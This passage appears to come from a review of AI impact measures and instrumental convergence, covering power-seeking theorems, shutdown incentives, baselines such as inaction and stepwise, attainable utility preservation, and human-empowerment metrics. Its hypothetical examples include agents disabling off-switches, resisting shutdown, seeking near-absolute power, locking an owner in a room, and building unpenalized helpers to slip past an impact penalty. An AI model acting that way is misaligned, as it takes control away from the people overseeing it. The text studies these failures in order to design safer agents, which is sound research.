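If Sia chooses once between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear when she has more options. Suppose two options have certain results, and a third is a coin toss between two other results. If the value she places on each result is drawn at random from a bell curve, she picks each certain option about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values to her, so its value is less likely to be very high.

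Sia is also biased towards keeping her options open. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If the prizes' values all follow the same distribution, she passes up the first prize nine times in ten, because it has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best.

Her bias towards keeping her present desires has the same source. If new desires would make her choose prize A, while her present desires let her pick either A or B, she usually does better by keeping her present ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues against the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

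Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning. He does find a bias towards keeping options open, but it can work against survival. Suppose an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and choose again if she lives, for up to nine rounds. She has ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. All else equal, she is much more likely to start by playing than by taking the safe option.

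It is also unclear whether an agent that prefers having more choices would want to get rid of people. Gallow points out that other people force an agent to make decisions, so a future without them may contain fewer choices. Trying to exterminate humanity might also leave a lot to chance, because the result depends on how people respond. Finally, a bias toward an outcome can be real but too small to make that outcome likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

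Tarsney finds a stronger tendency towards power than Gallow does, partly because the two count outcomes differently. Suppose a robot can reach only the kitchen without the master key, but either the kitchen or the cellar with it. In Tarsney's framework, the robot cares only about where it ends up. Half the time it prefers the cellar and takes the key. Otherwise the key makes no difference and it decides at random whether to take it, so overall it takes the key three times in four. Gallow lets an agent also care about what it did on the way, so being in the kitchen with the key and being there without it get separate random values. If the values of all three outcomes follow the same distribution, the robot takes the key two times in three, and in the remaining cases it strictly prefers not to have it.

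Gallow defends his way of counting with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi. Such an agent may not want to interrupt its calculations to repurpose the atoms of humanity, and a model shouldn't rule that preference out. This is fair, but independent random values are a strange way to represent it. Someone who builds a robot to fetch milk will probably get one that values similar deliveries similarly, whether or not it was holding a key.

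More realistic goals don't always strengthen the case for convergence, though. Gallow himself gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery, so the agent has good reason not to do either.

### When power can't rank the options

Tarsney's positive results apply when one position offers more power than another by one of his definitions. He also proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

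A version of his proof uses a draw that decides which of four rooms the robot will stay in permanently. Each room starts with one ticket. In one position, the robot can remove a room from the draw, which leaves the others with a chance of 1/3 each. In another, it can give one room two extra tickets, which raises that room's chance to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/6 each.

| Robot's utilities for the four rooms | Expected utility if it removes a room | Expected utility if it adds tickets |
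|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | **1** | 0.83 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | **0.50** |
| Independent and uniform, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A robot that likes every room but one would choose the power to prevent the worst outcome, while a robot that likes only one room would choose the power to promote the best. Which position most robots would choose therefore depends on which kind of robot is more common. Averaging over independent, uniform utilities gives a tie, but a different distribution would favour one position or the other.

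Tarsney thinks this problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal. Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and it can take a gamble that leads either to absolute power or to the worst outcome. If it expects 0.5 without the gamble, it would accept up to a 50% risk of the worst outcome. If it expects 0.95, it would accept at most a 5% risk. Absolute power probably can't exist, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

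How much the convergence argument predicts therefore depends on an AI agent's circumstances. An agent far more capable than everyone else might have a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. If many powerful agents and institutions check one another, seeking power is risky and closes off some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

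Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power, so the tendency to seek power may remain on balance. But developers know something about the preferences of a system they train, and they can try to instil the dislike. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to align them. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry people.

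### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later concluded that his early work on power-seeking misrepresented how AI systems learn, because it treated the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust a neural network. When an action earns a high reward, the program typically strengthens the computations that produced it. Turner compares reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how much a network changes after each example. This process does not guarantee that the trained network will aim at reward.

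He also came to agree with a critic that it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. The critic's example was human evolution. The best possible human for leaving descendants would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help us predict what real people do.

In 2024 Turner withdrew his endorsement of a post in which he had suggested that the theorems were beginning to explain why alignment is so hard. He still considered its mathematics correct but its speculation wrong. By then he was also less pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI.

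The theorems about optimal policies are still valid, but they describe agents that training may never produce. Turner thinks they still apply to systems that have learned to make plans and score them by some internal standard, if that standard replaces the training reward in the theorems. Tarsney's results hold under much the same condition, because they assume that the agent has a utility function, whatever it may be.

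The 2022 theorem assumes even less, only that the system is retargetable, and Turner considers it the better guide to realistic agents. His criticism applies more strongly to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because it assumes that the agent has learned a reward function as its goal.

Turner's criticism also matters for attainable utility preservation (AUP), depending on how a designer uses it. AUP's auxiliary rewards only measure ability, so it doesn't matter whether any system would aim at them. But the SafeLife researchers subtracted the penalty from the agent's reward during training. An agent trained this way learns habits that kept the penalty low in its training worlds, and those habits may fail elsewhere. An agent that calculates the penalty before each action doesn't depend on such habits, but it needs a good enough model of the world to do the calculation.

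### Goals that take time

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) avoids the dispute about random goals by starting from the fact that many goals take time. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating until a certain date, shutdown before that date makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, regardless of how many other possible goals are like it.

Suppose a task takes ten days, and each day there is a 2% chance that someone will stop the agent for good. The agent finishes 82% of the time. If completing the task is its only goal, it would give up as much as 18% of the value of success to remove the risk.

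Clark acknowledges that Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, but replies that having a goal gives an AI system a reason to keep operating. This reply is convincing for the tasks people give to AI systems, since nearly all of them take some time. But the reason lasts only as long as the task does. A robot fetching milk, for example, has this reason to avoid shutdown only until the milk is in the fridge.

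The argument also assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled. Such an agent sees intervention only as a loss, rather than as possible evidence that it has misunderstood the goal or is pursuing it badly. An agent that is unsure what its owner wants may prefer to leave its off-switch working, because the owner's decision to use it is useful information. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in AI systems.

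An agent with a settled goal could reduce the risk of intervention by removing the people who might intervene, influencing them, making itself indispensable to them, or doing as they ask so that they have no reason to stop it. Its choice depends on how much each option would interfere with its goal. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing people, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out making their off-switch useless. Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what an agent will do.

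### What the two uses of the thesis require

An argument for catastrophe needs much more than an incentive to seek power. Some AI systems must have goals that reward very large amounts of power, and they must have a chance to get it with downsides they would accept. Their other values must not stop them, and humanity must lose when they gain power. The theorems don't establish any of these conditions for a real system, so the argument also needs evidence about how AI systems behave and how people deploy them.

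A reversibility penalty doesn't rely on instrumental convergence at all. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) relies only on the claim that power would help with most goals, not on how often agents seek it. If agents seldom seek power, its penalty will prevent fewer disasters and may still reduce performance somewhat.

Gallow thinks some things on Bostrom's list would plausibly be useful to have. He adds that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is trivially useful, since cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. This is a good objection to an argument that predicts behaviour from the usefulness of power, but not to AUP, which is supposed to register changes in ability whether or not the agent wants them. AUP would give cost-free candles a small penalty because they help with few goals.

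In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. AUP has a simple one built in, on which an action promotes an auxiliary goal if it leaves the goal's attainable utility higher than the null action would.

Thorstad's complaint about permutations doesn't affect AUP either, because a designer can deliberately draw the auxiliary goals at random, but dreamland is a real difficulty. Suppose a robot can always settle into any of 1,000 internal states, such as counting a particular number of sheep, and each auxiliary goal gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. For a discount near 1, the average attainable utility per step is already 0.999, because almost every goal gives a high reward to at least one internal state. Gaining access to ten new rooms then raises the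 average by only about 0.00001. For a robot with no such internal states that could previously reach just one room, the same ten rooms would raise it by 0.42.

The designer therefore has to choose auxiliary goals that depend on the rooms and not on the sheep. Tarsney's example of the draw suggests including both goals that almost any room would satisfy and goals that only one room would satisfy. A set with only one kind could give a low penalty to an action that greatly increases the robot's ability to achieve the other kind.

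## What an action should be compared with

Both measures score an action by comparing its result with a baseline, and their users disagree about which baseline to choose. The choice matters because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. With the wrong baseline, an agent may stop people from doing harmless things or undo the work its designer asked for.

### Three baselines

Suppose a robot has been working in a house for an hour and now picks up a cup. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three situations with which a designer could compare the result:

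- The *starting state* is the house as it was when someone switched the robot on.
- The *inaction baseline* is the house as it would be now if the robot had done nothing for the whole hour.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the house as it would be now if the robot had done nothing on this one step, after everything it had already done.

Suppose also that a candle has burned down during the hour and that the robot moved a chair half an hour ago. The baselines differ in which of these changes add to the penalty for the current step:

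| Change | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candle burned down | Yes | No | No |
| The robot moved the chair earlier | Yes | Yes | No |
| The robot picks up the cup now | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, point out that each baseline depends on a different assumption about the world. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things as they like them. The inaction baseline is good if events already under way will lead to what people want. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

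### Two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to expose the faults of each baseline. Both contain a conveyor belt that moves an object one square to the right after every action.

In the first world, the object is a vase that will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and should then leave it alone. In the second, the object is a dish of sushi that a hungry person at the end of the belt will eat. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. Taking the sushi off the belt on the way adds no steps, but the agent should leave it for the person.

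An agent without any penalty did fairly well in both worlds, scoring 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi on the same scale as in the box world. Krakovna explained in her 2018 blog post that these worlds test for bad incentives that the penalty itself creates.

When the baseline is the starting state, the penalty rises once the person eats the sushi, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is full. The penalty rises even though the agent did nothing to cause this, so the agent takes the sushi away from the person to avoid it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

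The inaction baseline removes the problem, because the person also eats the sushi in the imagined world where the agent never acted. But it penalizes the agent for saving the vase, which breaks in that world. Suppose the penalty is 2 for every step on which the vase is whole when it would otherwise have been broken. An agent that saves the vase and stands still for the remaining 15 steps loses 30 of its 50 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break three steps later, it loses only 6. Canceling the effects of its own earlier actions in this way is called *offsetting*.

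With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to do either. Any penalty for lifting the vase applies once, on the step that earns the reward. After that, the vase is safely off the belt in the baseline, so putting it back would count as a new impact.

The table below combines the published results for the two worlds, with separate rows for penalties that count only losses and penalties that count all changes.

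| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | As wanted | Puts vase back | As wanted |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | As wanted | As wanted | As wanted |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Takes sushi | Puts vase back | As wanted |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Takes sushi | As wanted | As wanted |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Takes sushi | Puts vase back | As wanted |
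| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Takes sushi | Mixed | As wanted |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Takes sushi | Puts vase back | As wanted |

The good results for unreachability are misleading. In the sushi world, the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always the maximum and doesn't affect its choice. The same insensitivity made the agent push the box into the corner.

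Undiscounted relative reachability does well with the inaction baseline because an agent that has saved the vase could still break it. The agent hasn't lost access to any state, so it has nothing to offset. That works only if the designer is willing to ignore every change the agent could reverse, however slowly.

Turner and colleagues found much the same in their five worlds when they changed only AUP's baseline. The agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back after rescuing it when the baseline was inaction. It passed every test with the stepwise baseline.

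The two teams got opposite results for the off-switch when they used the starting state as the baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch. None of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did, and they suggest this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's result is easier to understand, because the agent was on at the start and being off is a very large change from that.

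### Harm that comes later

The stepwise baseline leaves out the agent's earlier actions, which prevents offsetting but also causes it to miss delayed harm. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a belt that will drop it three steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole and the robot could still pick it up, so both measures show little loss. By the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall, because the vase would fall even if the robot did nothing.

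*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* illustrates the problem using a vase that an agent drops from a high-rise building. This isn't the best example for measures based on what the agent can still do, because if the agent can't catch the vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and the penalty applies at once. The difficult cases are those where the agent could still prevent the damage but won't.

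The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*, which the full version of AUP used in its gridworlds. It compares what is predicted to happen if the agent acts and then waits with what is predicted if it only waits. In the first prediction the vase falls off the belt, and in the second the vase never gets onto the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, so any harm after that step isn't counted. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and average the differences, giving the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. With undiscounted reachability as the measure and a discount γ of 0.9, the penalty for putting the vase on a belt that drops it after three steps is 73% of the penalty for smashing it immediately. If the belt takes thirty steps, the figure is only 4%. Raising the discount to 0.99 increases this to 74%.

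Rollouts require a model that can predict what happens if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model, and their method of calculating the average assumes a deterministic environment.

A rollout can also exaggerate an action's impact. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes the agent does nothing after take-off, so the agent can't prepare to land, and the penalty reflects a fall that wouldn't actually happen. They suggest predicting what the agent would really do next, but a designer would then need to know the agent's policy to calculate the penalty that shapes that policy.

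Even a perfect rollout leaves one kind of delayed harm uncorrected. In an example from *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Let the loss of the vase count as 1, and ignore everything else:

| Baseline and penalty | Opens door, leaves it open | Opens door, closes it |
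|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | 1 | 2 |
| Inaction | 1 for each step after the vase breaks | 0 |

The stepwise penalty applies when the agent opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty counts all changes, as AUP's does, closing the door increases the penalty, because saving the vase changes what would otherwise happen. Only the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door.

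So a designer sometimes wants offsetting. The agent should close the door, which it opened only to reach the shop, but it should leave the vase safe, because saving it from the conveyor belt was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases, and the stepwise baseline rules it out in both.

### A car on a winding road

All of these comparisons except the one with the starting state treat doing nothing as a reasonable reference. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a winding road would go off the road and crash if it stopped acting at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

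AUP can even give an agent a lower penalty for doing extra damage. Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the car stays on the road and 0.1 if it crashes, as it would if the agent did nothing. Steering round the bend changes the value of each goal by 0.9, for a penalty of 9. If the agent also spills the coffee, the value of one goal, "have a clean seat", falls to 0. That is only 0.1 from the baseline, so the penalty falls to 8.2. The spill lowers the penalty because it makes the outcome a little more like a crash. Rollouts don't help, since a car that steers once and then does nothing will crash at the next bend.

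Going back to the inaction baseline may not help either. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline than doing nothing, but say such baselines are hard to define without knowing the task. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a policy that is safe for the agent and its surroundings, but consider designing one for continuous control an open problem.

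*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* instead treats the baseline as a description of what happens by default, which may be bad, and uses it only to separate what the agent caused from what it didn't. This makes sense for sushi on a conveyor belt, but less sense for a car, because once the agent has started driving, it is responsible for a crash that follows from its doing nothing.

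### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

The same paper tries to put the whole subject on a firmer footing by starting from tasks that might come later. It imagines that when the agent's current task ends, someone gives it a new one in the same surroundings, so a vase that the agent has broken stays broken. Each new task is to reach some particular state, and in the simplest version every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent receives its usual reward plus an auxiliary reward:

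r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of its goal from the state s, and β is a weight. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. This treats the discount γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step.

By itself, this reward makes the agent interfere, because any future task that involves the sushi becomes impossible once someone has eaten it. The paper defines an *interference incentive* as present when, with the reward for the current task removed, some other policy would earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy (doing nothing, for example). The agent then has a reason to depart from the baseline that is unrelated to its task.

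The smallest example has two states, and doing nothing leads irreversibly from the first to the second, as when a person eats a dish. The agent has a reason to prevent this whenever F(1) > (1 − γ)F(2), where F(1) and F(2) are the probabilities that a future task will need the first or the second state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the agent lets the person eat only if future tasks are at least a hundred times as likely to need an empty dish as a full one.

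The remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. When a future task arrives, both agents head for the goal, and the real agent collects its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent therefore gets no reward for keeping a goal attainable if it would have been unattainable under the baseline policy.

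The paper proves that this removes every interference incentive in a deterministic world. The larger of n and n′ is always at least n′, so no policy can get more than γ^n′ from a task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets this maximum on every task.

The proof fails when chance is involved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase has a 90% chance of surviving in its world and an independent 90% chance in the reference agent's world, so there is an 81% chance that both agents can complete a task that needs the vase. Blocking the person raises this to 90%, which gives the real agent a reason to interfere. The paper fixes this by using the same random events in both worlds, so that the person comes in both or in neither. Doing nothing then also yields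 90%. The paper leaves open how to arrange this outside a simulation.

Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. The reference is then a 90% chance that the vase stays intact, so the agent would gain nothing by blocking the person. But an agent that blocked the person and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would also match the reference exactly.

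### What the new reward changes

In a world without chance, the future-task reward is very close to relative reachability. Let a be the reachability of a goal from the current state and b its reachability from the baseline state. The task is worth the smaller of a and b, which we can rewrite as

min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0)

Averaged over all goals, the second part is the relative reachability penalty. The reward for b is new and depends only on the baseline. With the starting state or the inaction baseline, the agent can't influence b, so this reward makes no difference. With the stepwise baseline, the agent's earlier actions shape later baselines, so the reward for b gives it a reason to take the sushi off the belt and keep it in those baselines. The future-task reward is therefore unsafe to combine with the stepwise baseline.

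The new reward also removes an incentive to hurry. Relative reachability applies the full penalty on every step until the task ends. At a discount of 0.99, an agent that has broken a vase accumulates about 10.5 times the one-step penalty if it finishes ten steps later, and about 64 times if it finishes a hundred steps later. With the factor D(s), the total equals the one-step penalty in both cases.

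The researchers tested the method in the sushi world and four others: one with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, the box world, and two with two or three boxes between the agent and coins it must collect. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
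|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method succeeded wherever the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network ran in all five worlds, but in the hardest it still trapped about one box in three. These experiments support the proof about interference but don't address offsetting, because the researchers left out the conveyor belt with the vase, where the inaction baseline had already caused problems.

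### Paying the agent to leave its work alone

*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* recommends the inaction baseline and discusses offsetting in an appendix. It proposes changing the reward for the task. The agent would earn points on every step that the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If the penalty for the rescued vase is 2 per step, a reward of 3 per step is enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. The agent would still close the front door, because it earns no reward for leaving the door open. The designer has to say which results belong to the task, but doesn't have to list side effects.

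Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm that comes with finishing the task. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards throughout. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection is the most serious, because preventing agents from resisting shutdown was a main reason for counting gains in AUP.

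Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting. If the designer has a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, they could forbid the agent to undo anything that follows from reaching its goal and let it undo the rest. The agent then could not undo the vase's survival, which follows from taking it off the belt, but it could close the door, which it opened before reaching the shop. Lindner and colleagues had no such method for tasks without a distinct goal.

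Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the inaction baseline goes back only a limited number of steps. A robot would then close a door it opened a minute ago, but wouldn't reverse a change it made last year that people may have since planned around. Within that window, it might still put the vase back on the belt, and it could still miss harm that arrives after the window ends.

### Baselines since 2023

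Few researchers have worked on the choice of baseline since Naiff and Goel's review, and newer papers mostly reuse an existing one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because, as Turner originally argued, it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. The paper counts only losses.

Some recent work compares actions with a more sensible alternative than doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. One of its examples is surgery that leaves a patient in the early stages of a disease worse off than a less invasive treatment would have. Comparing the surgery with a doctor's usual choice is more informative than comparing it with no treatment, but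 someone has to supply a reference action for each new kind of task.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another candidate, which Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference is how well things would be expected to go if the agent handed over every decision. Kosoy meant it for judging an agent's performance, not for measuring its impact. If a designer used it as a baseline for the car on the winding road, the car would be compared with a person driving round the bend, and the spilled coffee would count again. The agent would need to predict accurately how that person drives.

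## Whose options count, and whether the measure can do without human values

An owner who worries about a robot's impact wants to know what they will still be able to do after it acts, but attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the robot will be able to do. Turner chose the robot's abilities as a stand-in that a designer can measure without knowing anything about the owner.

### Why Turner measured the agent

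Turner's case depends on the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If badly chosen goals cause catastrophes because they reward power, an agent that never gains much power shouldn't cause one, whatever its owner values. The agent's own prospects are also simpler to measure than changes in the world. Anyone measuring physical change has to decide whether rearranging some distant stars would count as a large effect, but an agent that considers only what it could achieve can ignore those stars.

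He expected such an agent to be useful as well. If its owner asks for paperclips, it shouldn't build many factories or copy itself, because both would give it power. It could still make an existing production line more efficient. An owner who dislikes the result can switch the agent off, since it has gained no power over them. Turner accepted that the penalty holds back well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones. An AUP agent probably couldn't protect the world from somebody else's dangerous AI, because that would take a lot of power.

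In a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), a post that explains relative reachability and AUP, Turner rejected an interpretation that his first proposal had encouraged, that AUP keeps as many goals as possible within the agent's reach in the hope that people's real goal is among them. He answered that a thief could easily give back your television, but you may have no way to make him do it. He now thought it had been a mistake to introduce AUP with all possible goals. The aim was an agent that does its job without gaining or losing power. For example, an agent might make paperclips but be penalized for becoming more or less able to make them.

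### Where the agent's options and the owner's part

The example of the thief's television is also a problem for AUP, because the agent's abilities can stay the same while the owner's fall sharply. Suppose a robot that has carried a master key for years locks its owner in the bedroom. Each goal below is worth 1 when achieved, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and we ignore the time spent turning the key.

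| Goal | Robot, before | Robot, after | Owner, before | Owner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the bedroom | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Be in the kitchen | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Be in the garden | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0 |

The robot needs one more step to get into the bedroom, so its scaled penalty is 0.04, but the owner has lost more than half of what they could achieve. The designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the owner, such as "have the owner in the kitchen", but the robot can still achieve that goal by unlocking the door.

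AUP can also penalize an agent for helping. Suppose the owner is stuck behind a locked door, and a neighbour briefly offers the robot a spare master key. With the auxiliary goals used earlier for the key on the table, accepting the neighbour's key has the same scaled penalty as taking the owner's, 0.50, because the robot gains the same ability. A reward for freeing the owner could outweigh the penalty, but only if the designer had thought to include one.

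The locked bedroom shows another limit of the argument from power. AUP compares an action with what the agent could already do, and the robot already had the key. AUP is therefore much better at keeping an agent from becoming dangerous than at restraining one that is dangerous to begin with.

### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed the "twenty billion questions" measure with Levinstein, pointed out that an agent could exploit this gap. It could build a helper that pursues the same goal without any penalty, while keeping its own measured ability constant.

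This is easy when two agents are no better than one at the auxiliary goals. For example, having a copy doesn't change how soon the robot can reach the cellar, so the robot can build a copy that lacks the penalty and let it act freely.

If a powerful helper could make the robot better at an auxiliary goal, the helper has to cancel that gain to avoid a penalty. Suppose the goal is to wash dishes, and the robot can wash ten an hour alone or thirty with the helper. If the helper commits itself never to assist with dishes, the robot can again wash only ten, and the penalty is zero. It isn't clear how much such commitments would restrain the helper. Keeping thirty different abilities of the robot exactly unchanged might be inconvenient, and the helper couldn't use up electricity that the robot needs. But it could give the robot a large battery and take the rest of the supply for itself.

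One possible fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. The designer then needs a rule for what counts as a helper, and it's hard to write one that covers a program the agent wrote, a firm it hired and a person it persuaded to help.

Turner's paperclip version is a more promising fix because it uses the agent's own goal as the measure. A helper that makes paperclips raises the number of paperclips the agent can expect, and the penalty should register that increase. But an agent that already knows how to build a helper can count on building it later, so its attainable utility is high before it starts, and building the helper now instead of one step later hardly changes it. An inaction rollout would detect a helper that keeps working while the agent waits, as long as the prediction runs far enough ahead.

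Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, requires every helper to inherit the agent's own values exactly. This requirement covers helpers that the agent creates through an action labelled as creating one, but an agent that can write files and run programs may have other ways to create them. Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the inherited values, and proves that no program can decide, for every such altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave. A program that could do this could also decide whether any given program will ever stop running, which is impossible. It is feasible to check whether an altered agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

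None of these repairs closes the gap in general.

### Free of values, safe and useful

Some critics think the problem applies to impact measures in general. Barnett quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it was hard for an impact measure to have three properties at once: it doesn't depend on human values, it rules out every catastrophic plan, and it leaves the AI able to do something useful. Shah's main doubt about AUP was whether an agent with a strict enough penalty could do anything useful.

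The conflict is clearest when two plans differ only in how people feel about the outcome. Imagine an agent that runs a city's waterworks and earns a reward for killing bacteria in the water. It can use chlorine or a chemical that also poisons people. Suppose a value-free measure gives both plans the same impact, since each alters the same water to the same degree and uses equipment the agent already controls. Then no weight on the penalty can distinguish them, as with the chemical plant's waste. The designer has to give the measure some information about what people need, for instance by choosing auxiliary goals that require living customers.

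A defender of AUP would say that most catastrophic plans can be told apart from useful ones without human values, because the catastrophic ones require the agent to gain a lot of power. That is a fair reply for an agent that starts out weak, but it doesn't help with the waterworks, where the agent already has all the power it needs to poison the city.

Krakovna reached a conclusion similar to Shah's by a different argument. She expected random auxiliary goals to depend mostly on irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules. She thought it might be too hard to filter these out automatically, in which case no measure could be both useful and free of human values. Turner objected that his original proposal scored the agent's observations and not the state of the world, so molecules that the agent couldn't perceive would make no difference. An agent with good enough sensors would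 still have the problem, though, and a designer may not want to weaken the sensors, since the agent might need them to detect a poisonous gas.

But Krakovna also thought it mattered little whether an impact measure was free of human values, as long as it was easier to design than a complete account of what people want. She gave the example of a method that infers preferences from how a room looks when the agent arrives. If people have been walking around a vase for years and it is still whole, they have probably been taking care not to break it, and the agent can infer this without being told. She also suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, in the hope that the protection extends to the rest.

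Turner's reply, in a comment on Barnett's post, concerns what the measure is for. He listed only two ways in which repeatedly correcting an agent's goal could fail. The agent can change the world so that the right goal becomes impossible or much harder to achieve, even for an agent that has that goal. Or it can gain or keep so much power that people can't correct it.

Preventing the second kind of failure requires much less than knowing the right goal. For a household robot, the off-switch has to work, the owner has to be able to reach it, and the owner has to know roughly what the robot is doing. Two owners who disagree about religion and tidiness would need the same three things. These requirements still reflect a preference for human control, so the measure isn't strictly neutral, but few owners would dispute that preference.

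The reply is less convincing about the first kind of failure. Judging whether the right goal has become harder to achieve requires some idea of which goals might be right, so someone must again choose auxiliary goals. Correction also works only for mistakes that people notice in time. An owner can reprogram a robot that keeps moving the chairs, but the first people will have drunk from the tap before anyone can correct the waterworks.

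### Measuring what people can do

If the aim is to protect people's ability to act, a designer could measure that ability directly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent whose sole objective is to increase people's power, without learning what any of them wants. In a later theoretical paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), they note that their measure uses the human's perspective, while AUP and reachability use the agent's.

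They define a person's power in bits, as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals g that the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted to. This probability takes account of what the robot will do and of how people really behave, mistakes included. Someone who can choose freely among eight rooms has a power of 3 bits, and someone locked in one room has none. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two new outcomes, makes four goals achievable with probability 1/2, and is worth 0 bits.

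This measure would therefore heavily penalize the robot that locked its owner in the bedroom. It would also reward the robot for letting out an owner who got stuck by accident, because that increases the owner's power. An AUP penalty gives the robot no reason to let the owner out.

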